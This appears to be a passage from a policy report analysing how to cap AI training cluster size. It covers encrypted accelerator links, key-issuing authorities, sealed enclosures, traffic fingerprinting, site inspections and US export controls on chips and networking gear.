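The protocol uses slow public-key cryptography only to distribute the session keys. It encrypts the training data with AES-GCM, which is fast enough for high-speed links.

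The cap depends on the third step. An authority that receives the whole graph, which individual switches lack, can count all the accelerators that data could reach through any chain of connections and refuse the request if the total is too high. An owner gains nothing by leaving connections out of the declaration, because the devices at either end wouldn't get each other's keys. The decentralized version can verify that a device is genuine, but nobody counts the devices unless the table is limited to an approved group.

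Both earlier designs for limiting connections fit this protocol. A fixed set is a graph that never changes, while an adjustable cap lets the authority approve a larger graph later.

The number of permissions depends on how the owner divides the work. If each of the 16,384 accelerators in Meta's run had needed to send data directly to every other one, the graph would have had about 268 million connections. In Meta's layout, each accelerator had seven partners for tensor parallelism, at most 15 for pipeline parallelism and at most 127 for data parallelism, which makes at most about 2.4 million connections in total. Each connection requires a public-key operation in the fifth step. Petrie and Aarne expect this work to become significant only if very large clusters need direct communication between all devices.

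### The cost of encryption

Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take about 3 percent of its computing power, energy or board space. The calculation has four parts:

1. AES with a 256-bit key processes data in 14 rounds of about four operations each, or roughly 50 operations per byte.
2. Authentication adds about half as much, for a total of 75 operations per byte.
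3. NVLink carries up to 900 GB/s, counting both directions, so encryption needs 6.75 × 10¹³ operations per second.
4. An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. Dividing the two gives 3.4 percent.

The table applies the same method to other links. Petrie and Aarne's PCIe line mistakenly lists the memory bandwidth of 3,000 GB/s, but the correct 128 GB/s gives the 0.5 percent they state. The network card row is an additional calculation using the same assumptions.

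| Traffic | Bandwidth, both directions | Share of an H100's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator memory | 3,000 GB/s | 11% |
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | 3% |
| PCIe | 128 GB/s | 0.5% |
| 400 Gb/s network card | 100 GB/s | 0.4% |

The last row matters most for a cap on cluster size because traffic between servers leaves through the network card. Encrypting only that traffic takes about a ninth of the resources needed to encrypt NVLink traffic.

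These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates of the amount of hardware needed for encryption. They don't predict how much training would slow down, because dedicated circuits would handle the encryption while the rest of the chip kept computing.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured how much confidential computing, a mode that encrypts data as it moves between chips, slows a server with eight B200s. With the mode on, a dense model with 41 billion parameters took 15.8 seconds per step instead of 13.95, an increase of 13 percent. A mixture-of-experts model took 11 percent longer. At those rates, a 90-day training run would last 100 to 102 days. When the dense model used 8-bit arithmetic, the slowdown rose to 24 percent.

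Asad and Grunseid attribute all of the training slowdown to encrypted communication between GPUs, since the arithmetic ran at full speed. In a separate test on four GPUs, all-reduce speed fell 16 percent, from 185 to 156 GB/s, although their table gives the drop as 10 percent. Small messages slowed more, with delays rising from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds.

The training jobs were close to a worst case because they used tensor parallelism or spread experts across all eight GPUs, which puts heavy traffic on NVLink. A limit that encrypted only the traffic between servers would avoid this loss. Inference also loses less. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports a throughput loss of 1 to 7.5 percent for a large mixture-of-experts model on B300s.

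For traffic between servers, Asad and Grunseid report that NVIDIA's current confidential mode blocks network cards from reading GPU memory directly, so data has to pass through the server's main processor, which encrypts and decrypts it at about 10 GB/s per GPU. They did not test training across servers. In the earlier estimate for Llama 3, each accelerator sends 12.6 GB per step with two-byte gradients, which at 10 GB/s would make each 6.2-second step up to 20 percent longer. With the 19 GB that Meta's own method sent, the step would be up to 31 percent longer. The real slowdown could be greater, because incoming and outgoing data may compete for the same processor core.

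A newer standard, TDISP, should remove this detour. Once the system has verified a GPU and a network card, TDISP lets them exchange encrypted data directly. But the GPU, the processor, the network card and any PCIe switch between them have to support it, and Asad and Grunseid's system did not. A network card that did its own encryption wouldn't need the GPU's confidential mode, but data would then travel unencrypted between the GPU and the card.

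### Three places for the check

A guarantee processor could sit on the accelerator die or in the network card. A sealed enclosure around the accelerator and the network card would make the check harder to bypass.

| Place | What it contributes | Can it go on existing accelerators? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator die | Can check every link, including NVLink | Not as new hardware; possibly as firmware on some chips | Needs the chip maker and takes years |
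| Network card | Checks traffic through that card | Yes | The owner could connect the accelerator another way |
| Sealed enclosure | Keeps the approved card as the only fast path | Yes, around a server, rack or larger group | Makes cooling and repairs harder |

**The accelerator die** offers the strongest protection. Signals inside a chip are much harder to tamper with than a cable or a separate part, and every chip leaves the factory with the check built in. But accelerator designs are secret, so a rival government would find it hard to confirm that the check has no hidden weaknesses. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting the guarantee processor in a separate block of the chip and publishing only that block's design.

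The circuits could be small. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) simulated ways to slow an A100's on-chip memory on command. Their circuits needed fewer than about 10,000 flip-flops, which each store one bit, and reduced performance by up to 80 percent. These circuits don't authenticate other accelerators, but they suggest that a chip could respond to a violation by slowing down instead of shutting off.

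Some existing chips might need only new firmware. NVIDIA's GPUs contain small general-purpose processors for security and management that run only firmware NVIDIA has signed. If a chip already had the necessary encryption circuits, an update might use them to check cluster membership. NVIDIA would have to write the update, and owners would have to install it. Petrie and Aarne caution that skilled physical attacks can sometimes defeat signature checks on firmware.

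**The network card** is the option Petrie and Aarne recommend to outside developers. It already handles the traffic between servers and often has encryption circuits, and owners can replace it without changing the accelerator. Amazon, for example, uses its own Nitro cards to separate customers from one another. Petrie and Aarne estimate that studying existing cards would take two to four person-years, and that designing a new guarantee processor would take another 10 to 40.

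The card can enforce the cap only if the owner can't replace it with a different one. GPU firmware could prevent this by accepting only cards with an approved identity. TDISP might provide a basis for this check, since it already requires the system to verify a device before trusting it. But in NVIDIA's published modes, the user's system chooses which devices to trust, and a cap would have to remove that choice.

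**A sealed enclosure** can make the card the only fast path without changing the GPU. A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors that someone has opened it, which suits a treaty whose members want to avoid being caught. A tamper-responsive enclosure detects the intrusion and permanently disables the accelerator, so it is also meant to work against a government that openly abandons the treaty.

IBM and Private Machines already sell small cryptographic devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US security standard that covers physical protection. Accelerators are harder to enclose because a single B200 can give off 1,200 watts of heat. Liquid cooling helps because pipes can carry heat through the enclosure wall, or a heat exchanger can transfer it without letting outside coolant into the sealed part. Petrie and Aarne think national governments could probably defeat the best current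 enclosures, but the cost per device is unknown.

Large enclosures, which could be as big as the whole data center, are faster to build because they need less adaptation to a particular chip. But opening one gives access to many accelerators, and larger enclosures need opening for repairs more often. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's finding that confirmed hardware problems caused 78 percent of its unexpected interruptions, or about 327 in 54 days. At that rate, a sealed group of 72 accelerators would have a hardware problem about every 38 days, and a server with eight would have one about every 11 months. Many of these faults would not require opening the enclosure, and spare accelerators inside could replace those that failed. Spares work better in racks where all GPUs connect to central switches than in Google's torus, where a failed chip also interrupts its neighbors' traffic.

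### Retrofit and replacement times

Petrie and Aarne expect accelerators with built-in hardware to take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in the largest training runs. This includes one to four years to add the hardware to all leading designs and, according to figures from the research organization Epoch AI, another 2.7 to 3.9 years before the previous generation is no longer useful for such runs. If chip makers started in January 2027, the change would be complete between autumn 2030 and the end of 2034. CNAS's and Ansari's estimates imply an overlapping range of mid-2032 to early 2035.

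The older chips would remain. Petrie and Aarne cite growth in NVIDIA's installed computing power of about 2.3 times per year. If that rate continued and nobody retired any chips, those already in use would still provide about a tenth of the total after 2.7 years and 4 percent after 3.9. Slower growth would leave them with a larger share. Unless a rule covered these chips separately, owners could combine them without any check.

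Retrofitting would be faster. Petrie and Aarne think deployment could take two to four years if the new parts are easy to integrate, and they estimate that a major development project would cost $10 million to $100 million. In April 2025, they argued for large-scale deployment by 2027 because companies planned to build many large data centers before 2030. A project that started in January 2027 would finish between 2029 and early 2031, which would be too late for much of that construction unless owners added the parts afterward.

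Governed network cards and sealed servers could cover existing accelerators until chips with built-in checks replaced them. The main uncertainty is whether companies would accept the new cards. The largest cloud companies have their own software for configuring and encrypting their networks, and replacing it would be expensive.

### What current hardware already does

NVIDIA has added much of the necessary encryption over three generations of accelerators:

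| Hardware | NVLink encryption | Largest protected group |
|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 (Hopper) | No | 8 GPUs, with NVLink unencrypted |
| B200 and B300 (Blackwell) | Yes | 8 GPUs |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Yes | 72 GPUs |

A Hopper GPU in single-GPU confidential mode can already block other GPUs from its protected memory. The eight-GPU mode lets GPUs share data, but over unencrypted NVLink. NVIDIA reports that attestation in this mode covers the server's four NVLink switches as well as its GPUs, so a user can check the configuration of both.

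Blackwell added circuits that encrypt NVLink at close to full speed. According to the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, NVIDIA enabled them for confidential computing on the B200 only in a later driver release. A chip can therefore contain the necessary circuits before anyone can use them.

For Vera Rubin, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a single protected area of 72 GPUs and 36 processors. StorageReview reports that the rack encrypts data on every internal connection. The system is in production, and TechEDT's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave and SpaceXAI among the cloud providers adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing.

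The GPUs can also prove their identity. NVIDIA puts a private signing key into each Blackwell GPU during manufacturing, and software can't read it. The GPU uses this key to sign a report on its hardware and firmware, and NVIDIA's online service compares the report with known good values. In confidential mode, programs can use the GPU only after this check succeeds.

Network cards and DPUs have similar functions. NVIDIA claims its DOCA software can encrypt traffic at up to 800 Gb/s in Vera Rubin racks, half the speed of each GPU's connection to the training network. The BlueField-4 DPU also gives an operator a single point from which to set up and isolate parts of a large system. Broadcom's Thor Ultra can prove its identity and firmware. Given these products, a gatekeeper card would probably need little new encryption hardware.

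None of these features limits the size of a cluster. The eight-GPU and 72-GPU groups are the largest that NVIDIA's confidential mode can protect, but an owner can turn that mode off and connect more accelerators as usual. NVLink encryption also covers only traffic inside the server or rack, while a cap on cluster size mostly concerns traffic between racks.

As with DPUs, an owner subject to a cap might want the protection to fail. Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude sophisticated physical attacks from the threats that NVIDIA's design addresses. That exclusion is reasonable for a customer who rents from an established cloud company, but a cap would need stronger physical protection against an owner with unlimited access to the hardware.

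### Repairs and switches that calculate

Large clusters would often need new approvals, because a replacement accelerator has a different identity. If each of Meta's 327 hardware problems had required a new device, the owner would have needed an approval about every four hours. At the same failure rate, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would need one about every 40 minutes. Approval would therefore have to be automatic, and an expensive training run could stop if the approval service failed.

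Approving spare accelerators in advance would reduce this risk. The authority could count the spares toward the cap, or it could issue a spare's keys only after canceling those of the failed device it replaces. The second method is fairer to the owner, but the other devices in the cluster would have to stop accepting the old keys.

Encryption also conflicts with in-network computation such as SHARP, unless the switches have their own guarantee processors to decrypt the gradients and encrypt the sum. This would bring some switches back under the limit, but an owner could still use ordinary switches by giving up in-network computation.

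Giving it up would slow a run like Llama 3 only slightly. Each accelerator would send 12.6 GB per step instead of about half that, which would take an extra eighth of a second at 400 Gb/s. That is 2 percent of a 6.2-second step, even if none of the communication overlaps with computation. NVIDIA's confidential mode already involves a similar loss, because it blocks a feature that lets NVLink switches copy data to several GPUs at once.

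### Who issues the keys

The authority that approves clusters could stop a company's training run by refusing or delaying approval. It would also learn how each company arranges its accelerators, which can be a trade secret. NVIDIA is the obvious candidate for this role because it already installs the identity keys and runs a service that checks them. But China would be unlikely to give a US company control over its clusters, and other governments might object too.

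Petrie and Aarne propose that a guarantee processor accept an update to the device's rules only if at least *k* of *n* designated parties have signed it. The same method could apply to cluster approvals. Raising *k* would make a cluster harder to approve but easier to block, since *n* − *k* + 1 refusals are enough to block it. With five parties and a threshold of three, three would have to cooperate either to approve a cluster or to block one. With only two parties, either both must sign, which gives each a veto, or one signature is enough, which lets each approve its own clusters.

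The parties also have to agree on which devices are genuine. Petrie and Aarne suggest that every party that monitors manufacturing should publish its own table of public keys for others to compare. They also suggest publishing the guarantee processor's design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips, to make hidden weaknesses less likely. A device could also contain three processors, each from a different manufacturer, and follow the majority.

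Approvals should probably expire, because an owner could otherwise ignore a lower cap. Petrie and Aarne discuss licenses that an accelerator has to renew regularly. A three-month license could delay a new rule by up to three months. With a shorter license, changes would take effect sooner, but the owner would depend more on the authority.

### Other paths out of the server

The check has to cover every fast connection. O'Gara and colleagues note that data can also leave an accelerator through the server's main processor, though training this way would be slower. They suggest increasing the delay on that connection as a deterrent, but this would also affect jobs that use it legitimately. A die-level check could cover this path directly. If the check were in a network card instead, the enclosure would have to prevent the use of other cards, and the front-end network would need its own limit.

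Each sender uses one session key for all its recipients, so a few compromised devices could expose or imitate the traffic of many others and connect groups that are supposed to be separate. To reduce the risk of imitation, Petrie and Aarne propose that each device occasionally use its private key to sign a summary of its past traffic.

A cluster also needs training text from outside and, if it serves users, their requests, so the guarantee processor can't simply reject all data from unapproved sources. In a related design for counting the computation behind a model, Petrie and Aarne suggest letting in small amounts of unexplained data and recording the total. Larger amounts would need an auditor to confirm that the data is what the owner claims. This could work for training text, which an auditor can sample in advance, but is impractical for live requests.

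They also suggest delaying outside data by a few seconds. That would work against standard data parallelism, where a five-second delay in each exchange of gradients would add about 80 percent to a 6.2-second step. But it would barely affect low-communication training. The groups that trained Covenant-72B exchanged updates only about every 21 minutes, so the same delay would add less than half a percent. Slowing such training would also require a tight bandwidth cap on the connection for outside data.

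## Could inspectors or trade controls catch an undeclared network?

Inspectors could probably find an undeclared network in a data center they can enter freely, because a network big enough for a large training run has to reach many racks. Trade controls are much less likely to catch one. US export rules focus on accelerators and the servers that contain them, while the switches that could connect them are ordinary goods with many other uses. A limit in network equipment therefore adds almost nothing against an owner who admits no inspectors.

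### The completeness problem

A traffic monitor measures only the links it covers, so its readings would be the same whether or not a hidden fiber ran to the next rack. A better monitor can't solve this, because it still wouldn't cover hidden cables elsewhere in the building.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates two tasks that a cap on cluster size would involve. Inspectors must account for everything that declared clusters do and establish that no large undeclared clusters exist. A determined violator would choose to evade the weaker check, so the chance of catching a violation is roughly that check's detection rate. Suppose a limiter detects 99 percent of violations on declared links, but inspectors find undeclared links only 60 percent of the time. The owner's risk of getting caught is then about 60 percent.

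An inspector could avoid part of the problem by checking what the accelerators compute instead of how they connect. Baker and colleagues describe power meters and other sensors that would estimate the total computing a site has done. If the declared jobs account for that total, a hidden link matters little, because no unexplained computing is left to use it. However, someone would have to rerun samples of the declared jobs on trusted chips, and the method still has unsolved technical problems. A bandwidth cap doesn't require such access to the owner's work, but it depends entirely on the search for other links.

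### Searching the building

Proposals for inspecting a site combine several measures.

| Measure | What it can establish | Access it needs | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First inspection of servers | No undeclared network parts at the start | The inside of each machine | Routine technical work, but no published trial for a cluster cap |
| Cameras and random visits | Nobody has changed the cabling since | Machine rooms, at short notice | Long used in nuclear inspections |
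| Sealed enclosures | Nobody has opened a server or rack | Installation and supervised repairs | Sold for small cryptographic devices |
| Radio shielding | No wireless link out of the pod | The whole pod | Established technology, but no published trial on an AI pod |
| Recording at the site's boundary | Outgoing data matches declared work | Every cable out of the site, and later reruns | Software simulation |

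Random inspections are more likely to catch a whole network than a single hidden cable. If each pod has its own limiter, every pod that joins a larger training run needs at least one undeclared link. A site with 16,384 accelerators needs 228 racks if each holds 72. If the owner had linked half of the racks, an inspector who opened five at random would have a 97 percent chance of finding at least one linked rack. If the owner had linked only 23, the inspector would have to open 20 to have an 89 percent chance of finding one.

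These figures assume that the inspector recognizes any undeclared link in an open rack, and that the owner can't remove the links before the visit. Cameras between visits would support the second assumption. The first is less certain because a rack contains a lot of legitimate networking, so the inspector needs an approved wiring plan to compare it with.

Repairs also make a site harder to monitor. At the failure rate Meta reported for training Llama 3, a site of this size would have about six hardware problems a day. Even if only some required opening a rack, staff would be changing parts almost daily. An inspector who came every few months would have to rely on cameras and repair records to check the work done between visits.

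Scher and Thiergart propose enclosing each pod in a Faraday cage, a conductive enclosure that blocks radio signals. They point out that a 500 Mb/s link, about as fast as a 5G phone's, might be enough for distributed training. That speed is 500 times their own cap and half of Lucid Computing's. Inspectors would still have to check the openings where power, cooling and the approved cable enter the cage.

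They also suggest a physical switch with two visible positions for the fast connection used to load models, so that a camera could record each change. Scher and Thiergart rate the whole approach as highly feasible within two years. They expect the problem of secret communication devices to be solvable but don't give a detailed solution. Lucid Computing's design also omits a full analysis of physical security.

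Ansari rates ordinary inspection visits as deployable now, though they are labor-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Ansari also describes a four-level scale for AI audits, whose top level includes short-notice inspections, destructive tests on sample hardware and continuous monitoring for active deception. The researchers who devised the scale judged that level not yet feasible. Inspectors could start checking cooperative sites soon, but they have no tested method for catching a government that is trying hard to deceive them.

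### Recording traffic at the boundary

Another option is to record everything that enters or leaves a data center. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a gateway on every external cable. The gateway first overwrites the parts of each packet that could carry a hidden message, and releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing reveals little. It then calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. The inspector receives only the hashes, and the owner stores the data.

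Later, the inspector can ask for the data behind any hash. A secure facility reruns the declared job and compares the results without showing the inspector the data. Optical splitters give each side a copy of the signals it needs to check, so neither has to trust a processor the other supplied.

This would help with links between sites, but it can't replace a limit on each pod. An owner could train on 100,000 accelerators inside one building without sending any gradients through the gateway. The recording might reveal the violation only when the owner tried to send the trained model out. Cankaya and colleagues suggest dividing the work among smaller gateways, but each might still cover thousands of accelerators.

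Some information could also leak through a model's ordinary answers, because a rerun doesn't always reproduce them exactly. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this leak at about 0.1 bits per token. In the worst case, a site with 200,000 GPUs that each write 2,000 tokens per second would leak 40 Mb/s, enough to send out a 1 TB model in less than three days. Spread over 2,778 racks of 72 GPUs, that is about 14 kb/s per rack, or a seventieth of Scher and Thiergart's cap. The leak is a serious problem for protecting a model from theft but a minor one for a cap on each rack. Software that gives identical results on every run would reduce it.

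The simulation handled about 39 Mb/s, while a single link at the edge of a data center typically runs at 100 Gb/s. Other researchers have built hardware that rewrites traffic at that speed, so the gap looks like an engineering problem. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Their design assumes that someone else has ruled out every other path out of the building, and it doesn't cover undeclared sites. Recording traffic on the declared cables therefore gives much better evidence about those cables, but doesn't show whether there are other cables or sites that weren't declared.

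Baker and colleagues consider placing monitors closer to the accelerators, where they could provide evidence about traffic between servers. At 100 GB/s, one monitor would fill a 1 TB drive in ten seconds, so it would have to keep only a random sample. No one has yet solved the problem of determining from such samples whether a cluster ran only its declared program. If the accelerators encrypted their traffic, the monitors would also need the decryption keys.

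### Three kinds of owner

How much any of this helps depends on what the owner will allow.

| Owner | Inspectors' access | What a switch-level limit adds |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative company under domestic law | Records, staff and machine rooms | A violation requires new equipment and physical work |
| State party to a treaty | Whatever the treaty allows | Evidence of compliance without access to models or code |
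| Holder of diverted chips | None | Almost nothing |

**A cooperative company** could add network checks to inspections it might face anyway. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes visits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency, or by accredited auditors. The company would submit its records, and the inspectors would then check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips against them and report any discrepancies. The visits would be meant to confirm where the chips are, but the inspectors could also compare the cabling with an approved plan.

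The switch-level limit would make a violation harder to keep secret. An engineer might otherwise combine two groups of racks by changing a few settings, but under the limit the company would have to buy equipment and lay cables, which produces invoices and involves more people. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs relatively ready to use, though their value depends on how many people know of the violation and how loyal they are.

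Some operators might accept strict divisions within their sites because these also protect their models from theft. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes purpose-built sites with separate partitions and one-way links, and concludes that they can be built today with proven technology. But the sites would also have fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, which make up a small part of the market.

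**Under a treaty**, a switch-level limit adds the most, because a government can give evidence of compliance without revealing its models or its users' requests. But a government also has far more money and secrecy than a company to help it hide equipment. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade most technical checks until researchers make substantial progress. They recommend combining several independent kinds of evidence, including interviews and national intelligence.

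Treaty inspectors would also have to look for undeclared sites. The treaty drafted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would use purchase records, electricity data and visits to find them. According to the paper, a data center with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city. The largest sites should therefore be hard to hide, but smaller ones are harder to find. Scher and Thiergart warn that low-communication training could combine sites with about 5,000 chips each. At 1,200 watts per B200, 5,000 accelerators would use 6 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment. Many ordinary industrial sites use that much power.

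Electricity data is much less useful for finding a hidden network inside a declared site, because most of the power goes to the accelerators and their cooling, whichever switches connect them.

A government can also leave the treaty. Limits in network equipment are easy to reverse, which Scher and Thiergart describe as both an attraction and a weakness. They cite the US withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran as an example of how priorities can change. Expelling inspectors would warn the other parties, but the departing state might only need to reconnect its old network to train at full speed. A limit built into the accelerators would take longer to undo.

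Someone who holds diverted chips chooses every switch and cable, and nobody checks them. A switch-level limit has no effect on this owner, because current accelerators work without approved equipment. The authorities would have to stop the chips from reaching the owner or find them afterward, and the search can go wrong. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that in November 2026 US lawmakers were examining whether officials had mishandled a chip-diversion investigation involving NVIDIA.

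### What trade rules cover

The newest US rule took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) presents it as a way to stop companies from getting around export restrictions by remotely using chips in data centers in other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a license if they know a data center will provide significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Because of the risk of diversion, the rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying US-based companies.

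"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. The total includes chips across "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system.

This comes close to a legal definition of cluster size that takes networks into account, but BIS applies it through licenses, company records and what an exporter knows, not through the switches. The export categories that Morrison Foerster lists cover advanced chips, computers that contain them, and related software and technology. An owner who already has the accelerators would not need a license under these categories to buy an ordinary switch.

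An older but more relevant entry on the US control list, 4A003.g, covers equipment specially designed to combine the performance of several computers over external links faster than 2 GB/s (16 Gb/s). Training networks are far faster than that, but a switch designed for general data-center traffic probably doesn't count as specially designed. The entry also excludes passive parts such as cables, and a class of network controllers that probably includes most network cards. Ordinary switches, cards and transceivers generally fall into less restricted categories for telecommunications or encryption equipment.

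The United States has recently paid more attention to networking imports. In July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) voted to bar sales of devices with key hardware from Chinese companies it considers security risks, including Huawei and ZTE (CNA, *FCC votes to bar sales of devices with parts from Chinese firms*, 2026). By August it was drafting an import ban on new Chinese optical transceivers (The Next Web, *The US wants Chinese optics out of its AI data centres*). China has 56 percent of the world market, according to Martindale's *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers* (2026).

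Techstrong.it's *Trump Administration Weighs Ban on Chinese Data Center Equipment* contrasts the proposed ban's focus on networking with the export controls on chips, and reports that officials fear data theft and disruption. A ban would change where American data centers buy their transceivers and might raise the price. It would not limit how many accelerators they could connect, or keep transceivers from buyers in other countries. The proposal suggests that a government can regulate networking parts when it has a reason to, although it is much easier to sort parts by country of origin than by what the buyer will connect with them.

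An export control aimed at AI clusters would have to let through an enormous legitimate trade. Buyers spent $10 billion on data-center Ethernet switches in early 2026, and that excludes equipment for office and telephone networks. Customs statistics don't distinguish between these uses, because the international code for switches also covers home Wi-Fi routers and some wireless headphones. A government could trace the fastest switch chips from their few designers to the switch makers, but the chips then pass through many sellers to customers who mostly have nothing to do with AI training.

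### Tracking switches or accelerators

The main argument for tracking switches is that clusters need few of them. A cluster built with 256-port switches needs only about one for every 85 accelerators. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA shipped nearly 4 million data-center GPUs in 2023. At one switch per 85 GPUs, connecting them would take about 47,000 switches.

Switch tracking might also help with accelerators that the authorities have already lost track of. Diverted chips are more useful in a large, fast cluster, and their owner may still have to buy the networking equipment to build one.

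But with so few switches, small mistakes in tracking them matter more. One percent of those 47,000 switches could connect two clusters of 16,384 accelerators, with some left over, while one percent of a country's accelerators would give whoever obtained them only one percent of its computing power. Someone building an undeclared network could also use older or slower switches.

Accelerators are easier to check as well. An inspector with a list of the chips' serial numbers can choose 300 at random and ask to see those chips. If one percent of the chips have left the site, the sample has about a 95 percent chance of including a missing one, whether the site has 10,000 chips or a million. This method can't find an undeclared switch, because the switch isn't on the list.

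Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centers because the supply chain for advanced chips is narrow, chips are closer to the activity a treaty would regulate, and distributed training can make several sites work as one. Baker and colleagues propose tracking random samples of chips from factory to destruction, using inspections, cameras and hard-to-fake identifiers. They expect existing chips to be a challenge, though inspectors could perhaps confirm later where many of them are and who owns them.

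BIS also considered a rule that would base chip licensing decisions on how much computing power a company planned to acquire, but withdrew it before issuing it, according to an analysis from Fudan University. Such a rule would limit the size of a company's clusters without regulating the network, because a company can only connect the accelerators it has.

If a cloud company legitimately owns 100,000 accelerators and has agreed to keep them in small pods, counting them is not enough to detect an undeclared network. Purchase records for networking equipment would also help inspectors. A two-layer network for 16,384 accelerators needs about 33,000 transceivers if the links to the accelerators are copper, and about twice as many if those links are fiber. If vendors had to report orders of that size, inspectors could compare them with the site's approved wiring plan and ask where any extra parts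 had gone.
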